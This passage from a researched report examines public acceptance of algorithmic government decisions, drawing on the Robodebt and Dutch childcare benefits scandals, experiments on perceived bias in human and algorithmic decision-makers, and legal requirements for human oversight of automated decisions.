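| What the system assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit the system thought she was due | $50 | $0 |

The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of the first 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, so her bill is $6,435, nearly everything she received, even though she owes nothing.

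If her employer had reported that she worked only in the second half of the year, the system would have averaged her pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The expert who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission wrote on Austaxpolicy that it was especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

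To get rid of the debt, the woman would have to show when she had worked, perhaps five years earlier. Early in the scheme, the department told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance team's phone number off them so that people would have to respond online, and it told staff to send callers back to the website.

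In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people the department wrote to made contact. Many had stopped claiming benefits years before and might have moved. Others logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual income, with no warning that the system would use their answer to calculate a debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt.

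### How the scheme lasted four years

The law required the government to use what people actually earned each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, raised this problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income wouldn't change.

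By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts. The government paused the system to fix some of its problems, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined whether it was lawful. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it was, and the system resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the four other people it investigated. It referred nobody for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

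Recipients who appealed sometimes won. An administrative tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. But the department kept using averaging to raise debts against everyone else. An appeal normally corrects mistakes only for people who appeal, and many recipients never understood how their debt had arisen. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

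Ministers kept the scheme going for almost three years after the newspaper reports. It ended after one of the government's most senior lawyers advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. By then it had claimed at least $1.763 billion, about $4,100 per person, and collected about $751 million.

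In 2021 the government settled a class action for $112 million, on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and recipients used them to argue that officials had known or hadn't cared that it was unlawful. The government settled again before a trial could decide this. Justice Beach approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026, and about 125,000 people have registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*).

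About 88% of the people who got these debts paid something or had money taken from them, but that doesn't show that they accepted the scheme. The Californian research on police and courts found that compliance is weak evidence of acceptance, and it was even weaker evidence in Australia, because the government could take the money without the person's agreement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

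Many of the Dutch parents had made only small mistakes. NL Times (2020) reported that from 2012 the tax office, which paid childcare benefits, regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare cost themselves. The office stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. A parliamentary committee found that a fraud investigation could follow "an administrative error without malicious intent", according to the Associated Press.

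The tax office used a self-learning algorithm, which finds patterns in past cases, to build risk profiles of applicants. The Dutch data protection authority found that this led to unlawful ethnic profiling of applicants with dual nationality and fined the tax office €2.75 million, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022). The tax office had fed second nationalities into its automatic risk classification, according to Enforcement Tracker, although it didn't need them to decide who was entitled to the benefit. The authority said the tax office should have deleted this information by January 2014. In May 2018 the records still listed over 1.4 million people as having a second nationality, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

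The software discriminated, and inspectors also used nationality when deciding whether to investigate a family, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported. The tax office later admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

A fairer algorithm would have made the checks less discriminatory, but the consequences would have been just as harsh. If the tax office checked 1,000 families and one in five had made an innocent mistake on a form, it would treat about 200 families as fraudsters, whether or not the algorithm used nationality to choose which families to check.

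People wrote and enforced the strict rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, criticised the lower house of parliament for paying too little attention to fairness when it helped draft the benefits law, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). A committee of judges concluded that judges had failed too. A second parliamentary inquiry, summarised by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), blamed all three branches of government and said that the implementing agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had failed to protect people. The Dutch affair is therefore a poor argument for relying on human review, because parents could take their cases to human judges and for years that did too little to help them.

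More than 1,600 children whose parents were caught up in the affair went into care, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and thousands of people were still waiting for compensation three years after the cabinet resigned.

### What people objected to

Recipients in Australia faced an automated system, wrong debts, a demand to prove their innocence and an office that was hard to reach, all at once. So the inquiries can't show how much each mattered, but some details help to separate their effects.

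It is hard to blame automation alone. The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. In 2015 the department also ran a version in which staff handled the cases, and they too raised debts from the employer's figures when recipients didn't respond. The woman in the example could have received the same bill from a person. Automation made it cheap enough to send such bills to hundreds of thousands of people.

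Recipients objected to being accused as well as to the sums. In 2021, 680 people filed objections to the settlement, and many said they felt shame and hurt at being wrongly labelled "welfare cheats". Some described suicidal thoughts, and one mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she says he didn't owe. People who write to a court are probably among the worst affected, so these accounts don't show how common such harm was. But they fit the standing explanation, since people labelled as cheats may feel that the government doesn't regard them as full members of society.

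Recipients heard this from ministers as well as from the letters. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the government approved the scheme, described himself as a "welfare cop", and the Royal Commission criticised ministers for talking about honest mistakes and fraud as if they were much the same. A more accurate computer system wouldn't have changed how ministers talked about recipients.

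Some people objected to the latest settlement even though their debts did not rest on averaging. It pays nothing to people whose debts Centrelink calculated from information they had supplied themselves, such as payslips. Five people had objected to this by March 2026, one of whom wrote that those excluded had suffered "pain and anguish when they have done nothing wrong". Five is very few among the roughly 116,000 people who had registered by then, and they may simply have wanted compensation. But people can resent how an office treated them even if they accept that it calculated their debts correctly.

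A British study helps to separate the effects of automation from those of being unable to reach an official. For *Precarious Experiences*, Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024) interviewed 11 people and surveyed 66 others about Universal Credit, which claimants manage mostly online. At the time, the system automated decisions only to prevent fraud. Claimants still described how dealing with it online could leave them with less power than the government, when their circumstances had already made it harder to cope. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that an office that is hard to reach can frustrate claimants even when officials make the decisions.

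A phone number on the letter would have helped some Australians, but only if the person who answered could do something about their case. Staff who took calls had instructions to direct people to the website. If the department had only added the number, it would have come close to human-washing, since callers would have reached a person who couldn't help them.

The reversed burden of proof probably did the most damage, because recipients owed money whenever they couldn't prove otherwise, even if the letter had gone to an old address, the website had crashed or the employer had gone out of business. Under the old procedure, the same problems would have left an official without enough evidence to claim a debt. Even a system that made many mistakes would have done less harm if it had only flagged files for officials to check.

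Many of the Royal Commission's recommendations follow this reasoning. The commission called for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, and a body that could audit them. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated systems work and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In the robot court experiments, people rated decisions as fairer when the decisions followed a flowchart that anyone could check. Robodebt's central rule fits in one sentence, so it would have been easy to disclose and simple enough to check in this way, but recipients didn't know what it was.

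### Efficiency, trust and control

The courts and inquiries set out to establish what officials had done, not to measure whether people trusted the government less or became afraid to claim benefits. A British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues tested how people's trust changes when they learn about similar faults in invented systems.

Each participant read one story about tax, one about welfare and one about bail, and some versions warned of a specific risk. In the welfare version about a government dependent on its AI, the office had laid off so many officials that nobody could find out why the AI was making mistakes about self-employed people with irregular incomes, a group similar to the people Robodebt got wrong. In the welfare version about decisions that were hard to challenge, a human officially approved every decision, but there were so many that most were not properly checked,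 and an AI handled the first appeal.

Wuttke and colleagues published their predictions before collecting the data. They expected efficiency to raise trust in government, and the risks to push trust and people's sense of control below the level for officials. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7, where a higher score for lost control is worse.

| Who does the work | Trust, all stories | Trust, welfare | Lost control, all stories | Lost control, welfare |
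|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.21 | 2.97 | 4.14 | 4.24 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 3.64 | 4.50 | 4.47 |
| AI, government dependent on it | 2.70 | 2.73 | 5.43 | 5.44 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 2.77 | 5.36 | 5.38 |
| AI, opaque | 2.66 | 2.57 | 5.43 | 5.58 |

The results match the predictions in all three areas. Trust was a full point lower among people who read that the government depended on the AI than among those who read about the efficient AI. Of the people who read about dependence, 82% felt a loss of control, compared with 45% of those who read about officials. In each group that read about a risk, about two-thirds or more wanted the government to use less AI.

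The welfare results are less clear. Trust was 0.24 lower than with officials when the government depended on the AI and 0.20 lower when the AI's decisions were hard to challenge, but both differences could be due to chance. Only the opaque AI was clearly trusted less than officials. People may have thought a flawed AI was no worse than the officials in the welfare story, who took four to six weeks over a standard application, overlooked documents and sometimes decided similar cases differently. Even so, people's sense of control fell sharply in the welfare stories.

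The wording may explain some of the loss of control. One of the two questions asked whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect people's lives. In the tax story about decisions that are hard to challenge, an "anonymous machine" made the important ones, so some people may have been repeating what they had just read. Both questions were also about the country in general, and a few paragraphs about an imaginary office probably don't change people's views of their country for long.

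Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government adopts AI because it works, gains some trust, cuts the staff who could do the job without it, and loses that trust when people find out that the change is hard to reverse. The experiment tested only part of this, because it compared people who had read different stories and didn't follow anyone over time.

The Australian government's own lawyers had raised the problem with averaging before Robodebt started. Participants in the experiment learned about the fault from one paragraph that nobody disputed, but in Australia ministers defended the scheme in the media, and the Royal Commission found that one of them had used information about benefit recipients to discourage criticism.

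## People who expect bias from human decision-makers

One hypothesis is that people who expect officials to be prejudiced against them find decisions by an algorithm more acceptable than other people do. Many people have met prejudice only from human officials, so an algorithm might look like an improvement to them. But in the Dutch childcare affair, both the inspectors and the software used parents' nationality against them.

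For this to happen, people also have to believe that the algorithm is less prejudiced than the official, by enough to outweigh whatever they lose by not dealing with a person. That loss can be large. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, the average job seeker would give up a human decision only if the AI wrongly rejected about 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. A woman who thinks a recruiter's prejudice causes five extra wrongful rejections for every 100 women like her might therefore still prefer him to an AI. So expected bias can push people towards the algorithm even if most of them still choose the human.

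### Reminders of inequality

*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested the hypothesis during the Covid-19 pandemic, three in the United States and one in Singapore, with 2,819 participants in all. Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals that were running out of equipment. A doctor decided which patients got priority at one hospital, and an AI algorithm decided at the other.

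In the first experiment, some participants also read that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its Covid deaths, and that there was some evidence that white doctors under-diagnosed Black patients. The third experiment used the same text. In the fourth, the text said only that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were dying at three times the rate of white people. The table shows how participants answered with and without these texts. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm) in the first and third experiments, and had to pick one hospital in the fourth.

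| Experiment and group | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| First, Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| First, White participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Third, Black participants | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| Third, White participants | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Fourth, Black, Latino and Indigenous participants | 21% chose the algorithm | 33% |
| Fourth, White participants | 17% chose the algorithm | 20% |

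In each experiment the text moved people towards the algorithm, and it had a larger effect on minority participants. The difference in effect was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the third or fourth. Even among minority participants who had read about the death rates, two-thirds chose the doctor when they had to pick.

Without the text, Black and White participants gave almost the same answers in the first and third experiments. If Black Americans already expected biased doctors and saw an algorithm as the remedy, they should have favoured the algorithm even without reading it, but they seem to have needed a reminder. Bigman and colleagues accept that people might turn against algorithms after learning about cases of algorithmic bias. They mention a real algorithm that systematically under-diagnosed Black patients, but their participants didn't read about it.

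The Singapore experiment gives another reason to doubt that people were comparing the biases of doctors and algorithms. Its 416 participants were undergraduates, and some read that over 95% of the country's confirmed cases were among its lowest-paid foreign workers, who slept 12 to 20 to a room in dormitories. Those students' preference for the algorithm averaged 2.41, compared with 1.96 among the others, and the increase came from those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder. But the passage attributed the cases to crowded housing and didn't mention prejudiced doctors, and an unbiased algorithm wouldn't change conditions in the dormitories. Perhaps reading about any unfairness makes people less attached to whoever is usually in charge.

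The third experiment partly supports this. Participants rated doctors' authority, including whether patients have a duty to obey orders they disagree with. This is close to the duty to obey in perceived legitimacy. Black participants who had read about the death rates rated doctors' authority at 3.05 out of 5, compared with 3.34 among those who hadn't. White participants' ratings didn't fall. But the text moved Black participants towards the algorithm by 0.55 points, and the loss of authority accounted for only 0.06 of that, or about a tenth.

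### When the evaluator is a man

Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, ran three experiments with 1,107 Americans (528 women). In the first, 76 women and 42 men who were unemployed answered questions about their age, education and family responsibilities. They would win 50 cents if an evaluator judged them more likely than another participant to find a job within six months, and they could choose an algorithm or a human research assistant as the evaluator. Among the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the assistant was a man, compared with 39% when the assistant was a woman.

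The second experiment asked people to imagine applying for their dream job. Among women, 46% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man, compared with 25% when it was a woman. In the third experiment, about a promotion, women's preference for the algorithm averaged 3.52 out of 7 when the human resources manager was a man and 3.02 when the manager was a woman.

The statistical evidence from the three experiments is weaker than their consistent results suggest. The third result only just reached significance (p = 0.0498). In the second experiment, the difference in the planned sample (44% against 31%) was not statistically significant, so Pethig and Kroenung recruited another 200 people and then found a significant difference. Adding participants after looking at the result makes a false positive more likely. However, the difference in the planned sample was already significant if they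 included people who had failed one of the two comprehension questions.

Men also chose the algorithm more often when the human evaluator was a woman, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis.

| Experiment | Women: human is a man | Women: human is a woman | Men: human is a woman | Men: human is a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people (chose the algorithm) | 66% | 39% | 71% | 60% |
| Dream job (chose the algorithm) | 46% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
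| Promotion (preference out of 7) | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

None of the differences among men was statistically significant, but all three are in the same direction. In the dream job experiment, the evaluator's gender shifted women's choices by 21 points and men's by 10, and by a rough calculation the difference between those shifts could easily be due to chance. So the result may partly come from people preferring to be judged by someone of their own gender, and not only from women expecting prejudice because employers have often discriminated against them.

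Women expected the algorithm to be slightly more objective than a male evaluator and slightly less objective than a female one. This fits the hypothesis, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance and men's answers followed much the same pattern.

The women may also have been wrong to expect less bias from the algorithm. The questions in the first experiment came from a model that Austria's public employment service developed to predict who would find work. That model gave unemployed women lower chances than men with the same characteristics. Pethig and Kroenung paid everyone the bonus and never ran an evaluation. If they had used the Austrian model, a woman who chose it to avoid a prejudiced male evaluator could have lost to a man who gave identical answers.

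### Bias in one's favour

The clearest case of people preferring a human they expect to be less impartial comes from Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*. They first asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager decides and one where an AI does. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 77% chose the manager. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One wrote, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm."

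In the second experiment, 369 people chose between a biased human and a computer program that ignored characteristics like race, gender and age to make decisions about hiring, redundancies, university admission and loans. Among those who read that the human preferred people with characteristics they shared, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% of those who read that the human preferred characteristics they lacked. When people knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 37% chose the human.

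This supports the hypothesis, since four in five people preferred the program to someone prejudiced against them. But most people were also happy to be judged by a person biased in their favor. Claudy and colleagues asked which procedure participants would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan, and Pethig and Kroenung told people in two of their experiments to think about their chances. So these choices show which procedure people think gives them the best chance. Someone can choose an algorithm for better odds without believing that it has a right to judge her, and perceived legitimacy requires that belief.

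Participants in that experiment were also told that the program was impartial. In the third experiment, Claudy and colleagues let people judge for themselves how biased each interviewer would be. This is probably closer to real life, where nobody tells applicants in advance that the interviewer is biased and the software isn't. The 318 participants imagined being a shop manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. About 19% of those who imagined being respected chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on. Expecting disrespect made people more likely to choose the AI, but most still chose the human.

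### Officials who share a person's background

People can also avoid a prejudiced official by dealing with an official from their own group. The conjoint experiment *Bureaucrat or artificial intelligence* offered this option, unlike the studies of doctors and shop managers. In October 2020, 970 Americans imagined having their welfare application checked for completeness and eligibility. They chose between reviewers who differed in race, gender, years of training and whether they were a government official or an algorithm.

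Respondents preferred officials to algorithms by about 10 percentage points. Training mattered more, since reviewers with five or six years of it were 30 points more likely to be preferred than reviewers with less than one. Black respondents preferred Black officials to other officials by more than 10 points, and also preferred them to the algorithm. The researchers had predicted that Black respondents would choose the algorithm over an official of another race, but found no clear preference between the two.

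That result is compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which people shift towards the algorithm without coming to prefer it. The usual preference for a human seems to have disappeared when the human was from another group. But only some of Black respondents' choices were between an algorithm and an official of another race, so the experiment could have missed a real preference for either one.

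The respondents also didn't hold a belief that the hypothesis needs, that the algorithm would apply the rules more consistently than an official, and they thought officials were better at applying equity. Participants in Claudy and colleagues' first experiment, however, thought AI was more impartial. Both views can be reasonable, because a reviewer who treats every file identically is impartial but may still be unfair to people whose circumstances the form doesn't capture. People who fear a hostile official want impartiality, while those who fear a rigid rule want a reviewer who will make allowances, and may expect that most from an official with a similar background.

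Contrary to Pethig and Kroenung's results, women favored a female official no more than a male one when the alternative was an algorithm. Checking a form leaves less room for prejudice than judging someone's career prospects, so the evaluator's gender may have seemed less important.

### When the algorithm discriminates

People who have experienced discrimination may also be quicker to notice it in a machine. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race who was similar to them in age, gender, education and economic status. Participants then read nine stories in which an automated system treated the two differently, for example by charging one more for a loan or sending one to an immigration officer at the airport. Half the participants read stories in which they were always treated worse, and the other half read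 stories in which the friend always was.

The 162 people of colour rated fairness about half a point lower out of 7, and trust 0.4 points lower, when they came off worse than when their friend did. White participants' fairness ratings hardly differed between the two versions, but their trust was 0.28 points higher when they lost out themselves. They were also less inclined to question the result. None of the stories gave race as the reason. White participants may have taken their own bad luck for a glitch but suspected racism when the system failed a friend of colour, whereas people of colour probably recognised a familiar pattern when it happened to them.

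People's reactions to a biased result also depend on how they explain it. In one experiment in Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026), 366 African Americans read about mistakes by a hospital's facial recognition system, which controlled new doctors' access to its buildings. Among those told that it had discriminated against Black doctors, willingness to recommend the hospital was 3.24 out of 7 if they learned that the system's training data was unrepresentative, and 4.04 if they didn't. In another experiment, 380 African Americans thought worse of a car insurer that overcharged Black customers if they were told its algorithm had used a stand-in for race (1.81, compared with 2.34 without that explanation).

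A third explanation, that the algorithm had followed a statistical rule based on past facts, made people more forgiving. Women who were given this explanation rated a university whose algorithm had disadvantaged female students at 4.66, compared with 4.11 otherwise. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti think people object most when an algorithm seems to sort them into groups as a prejudiced person would, and less when the result seems to come from a calculation. They worry that this muted reaction may make discrimination by businesses seem legitimate. An agency could exploit the effect by describing a biased system as statistical.

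They also analysed 2,244 complaints to an American financial regulator in which older people mentioned algorithms, computers or similar technology. Complaints containing words about discrimination were more negative in tone. This is weak evidence because the search counted any word containing "fair", which would include every mention of the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

Neither project included a human decision-maker who discriminated in the same way as the algorithm. The results show that marginalised people react badly to a biased algorithm, but not whether they would have reacted worse to a biased official.

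Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked whether people want algorithms to be neutral. Their 1,193 American participants read about an algorithm that helped either employers choose whom to interview or courts decide on bail. Some were told that it treated all groups alike, some that it favoured historically privileged groups and some that it favoured historically marginalised ones, while the rest were told nothing about how it treated groups. People of all backgrounds disliked the algorithm that favoured the privileged and gave their highest ratings to the one that treated all groups alike. On bail, participants who weren't White rated the algorithm that favoured the marginalised higher than White participants did. On hiring, race made no significant difference to ratings of that algorithm,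 but liberals supported it more than conservatives did.

People rated the neutral algorithm as fairer than the one they knew nothing about, so they didn't assume that an algorithm is neutral, perhaps because they had all read that it learned from past human decisions. Some participants first read about past discrimination by employers or courts, but this had no significant effect on their ratings of any of the algorithms. In Bigman and colleagues' study, reminders of inequality moved people towards the algorithm, but that study made people choose between an algorithm and a doctor, while these participants rated only the algorithm. Both results make sense if reminders of discrimination make people think less of human decision-makers without making them think more of AI.

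### Four settings compared

The direction of group differences varies across courts, policing, hiring and welfare. In courts, giving a judge the final say only partly closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions for Black liberals. In policing, Black respondents favoured a traffic camera more when the officers pictured were White. In hiring, women were less likely than men to complete recorded interviews but weren't especially put off by an AI evaluator. In welfare, claimants were more opposed to AI than non-claimants.

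The human alternative to AI differs between policing and welfare. A police officer can search a driver's car, while a welfare official can point out an allowance that a claimant missed. Claimants may oppose AI because they don't want to lose that help, so their opposition counts against the hypothesis only if they also expect prejudice from officials, which Dong and colleagues didn't ask them about.

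Who controls the system also matters. An algorithm can remove the prejudice of an individual official but not that of the institution that sets the rules. Most of the experiments in which people became more favourable to AI concerned the prejudice of individuals, such as a doctor, a recruiter or an admissions officer. Someone who distrusts the courts as a whole has little reason to welcome software that the courts chose and that learned from their past decisions. A traffic camera also belongs to the authorities, but drivers can check its decisions, so they don't need to trust the city as much.

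Finally, being harmed by a decision could make people favour either humans or machines. A driver whom officers have repeatedly searched might prefer a machine, while someone who received a false Robodebt bill might want an official. Dutch parents with dual nationality, who were harmed by both, might trust neither. None of these experiments compared people by what had happened to them. They used race, gender or benefit status as a stand-in, so a group's average may combine people whose experiences led them to opposite preferences. A direct test would ask people whose benefits had been wrongly stopped whether an official or a machine should decide their next claim, then compare the answers of those harmed by an official's mistake with the answers of those harmed by an automated check.

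These three factors fit the pattern, but this is weak evidence that they explain it. With only four settings, some explanation would have fitted almost any set of results.

### Small groups and mixed categories

Some of these results come from small samples. Pethig and Kroenung's only experiment with money at stake included 76 women, all White, so it can't show how Black or Hispanic women would choose. Bigman and colleagues' fourth experiment described Indigenous people as one of the groups at risk but included only 16 of them. Except for the Singapore students, nearly everyone in these experiments came from a paid survey website, so people who rarely go online are missing, as they are in the welfare studies.

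Researchers often combined minorities to get a large enough group, which can hide differences between them. Kim and colleagues grouped all people of colour together, and Lima and colleagues grouped everyone who wasn't White. In *Bureaucrat or artificial intelligence*, Black respondents expected more efficiency from reviewers than White respondents did, and Asian respondents expected less. Averaging the Black and Asian responses would have given a figure close to the White one.

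Poverty also differs from race and gender, and it takes different forms. The Singapore students who felt lower on the social ladder became more favourable to the algorithm after reading about inequality. In the fourth experiment on hospitals, which had American participants, perceived social status made no significant difference to responses. Welfare claimants opposed AI more than others did. A claimant who needs this month's payment faces a different choice from a student at an elite university who feels relatively poor.

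A Black woman on benefits belongs to several of these groups. The camera experiment suggests that facing a White officer would make her more open to a machine, and the recruitment experiments suggest that facing a male evaluator would do the same. The welfare experiments suggest that she would be warier of AI than most people. None of the studies tested which of these effects matters most for Black women on benefits when the benefits officer is a White man.

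## Where human oversight is required, and whether it works

When a woman is refused a disability benefit, the law where she lives determines what she can insist on. Some rules give her a right she can use herself, such as having an official look at her case again. Others require whoever builds or runs the system to take steps such as having trained staff supervise it, and she may never find out whether they did.

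### What the law gives people

In the European Union, the main right to human oversight comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations may not make solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people unless an exception applies. Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces the wording of the exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still have a human step in, and they can give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

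Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official takes a real part in the refusal, it doesn't apply, and the woman has only the ordinary routes of appeal. An office that passed off a signature as a real part would therefore avoid Article 22 and also keep the public's approval.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may usually make significant decisions by fully automated means if they provide safeguards. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system. People usually can't prevent such a decision, but according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must be able to make representations, obtain meaningful human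 intervention afterwards and challenge the decision.

DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) explains that the stricter rule still applies to decisions that use special category data, which is sensitive information such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion. A disability claim contains a lot of health data, so the woman would probably keep the stronger protection, but a job applicant rejected by a computer that read their CV probably wouldn't. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected to the loss of the general right.

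The British Act improves on the older wording in one way, by defining a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of British law that covers the police, now uses the same test. It is less clear how much involvement counts as meaningful. The regulator published draft guidance in spring 2026, which Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes as "relatively dense".

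The EU's AI Act mainly places duties on the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires makers to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Makers must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. A welfare claimant can't invoke either article, so if the welfare office puts an untrained temp in charge of oversight, a regulator can act but the claimant can't demand someone better. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems.

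The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before then. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes. Those uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list also includes welfare benefits and tools for judges. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

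New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to give candidates a notice explaining how to request an alternative process. Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules don't oblige employers to provide an alternative, so an employer can refuse the request.

| Rule | What the person can demand | What the operator must do | Applies in December 2026? |
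|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, a human and a chance to contest | Provide the safeguards | Yes |
| UK rules | A human and a chance to contest, after the decision; stricter protection for sensitive data | Provide the safeguards | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Nothing | Build systems that people can oversee, and assign competent overseers | No, from December 2027 for the listed uses |
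| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nothing that the employer must grant | Commission a bias audit and notify candidates | Yes |

### Where people want a human

Public opinion is stricter than most of these rules. Few Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide unsupervised. In a German survey on 71 uses of AI, respondents considered deciding legal cases high-risk and of little benefit to society.

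But people are less hostile when they think through a particular case. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both get legal advice from an AI, can't agree, and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. They then wrote down the risks and benefits they saw and rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

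On average, participants rated the legal advice 3.29 out of 5 and the mediation 3.28, both slightly toward the benefits end of the scale, even though the AI Act treats only the mediation as high-risk. They most often named errors as a risk of AI mediation, followed by the lack of a human element, and saw saving time as its main benefit. These ratings are weak evidence about criminal trials, because a rent dispute is fairly low in stakes and participants may have assumed that the parties could reject the AI's proposal.

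Participants disagreed about the human's role. One wrote, "Human communication and activity will always beat AI." Another wanted lawyers "sitting in the background", and some favoured the AI. People who thought AI fair in general were more likely to accept the risks. Participants' opinions of the German legal system and how often they had experienced discrimination made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that mistreatment makes people favour machines, although the survey covered everyday slights, such as poor service in restaurants, not treatment by judges.

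An American experiment, *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), tested more directly how much a human adds to the perceived legitimacy of a decision. About 600 people, recruited through an online marketplace, each read 30 short stories about government decisions. For about half, a computer program made the decisions, and for the rest, people did. The stories also varied in how often the decisions were wrong, from 10% to 50%. Participants rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, on a slider from −100 to 100.

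In the stories where a computer made the decision, the organisation either hired a professional to oversee it, told citizens that a program made it, or did neither. Ratings averaged 8.9 with an overseer, −3.9 with a notice and −26.4 with neither. The table shows how the results varied by decision. A separate group of 400 people had rated how critical each decision was to someone's life.

| Decision | How critical | Legitimacy when a program decides | Points gained by an overseer, compared with a notice |
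|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | −8.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| How to allocate school funds | 42.3 | −7.8 | 8.7 |
| Which areas police patrol | 42.4 | −5.5 | 16.8 |
| Who gets which health services | 66.9 | −11.3 | 12.7 |
| Who gets parole | 66.2 | −13.5 | 19.0 |

In Waldman and Martin's study, people thought a program was less legitimate when it made more important decisions. An overseer helped most with those decisions and made no significant difference for decisions about potholes. Waldman and Martin had predicted that an overseer would reassure people less when more was at stake.

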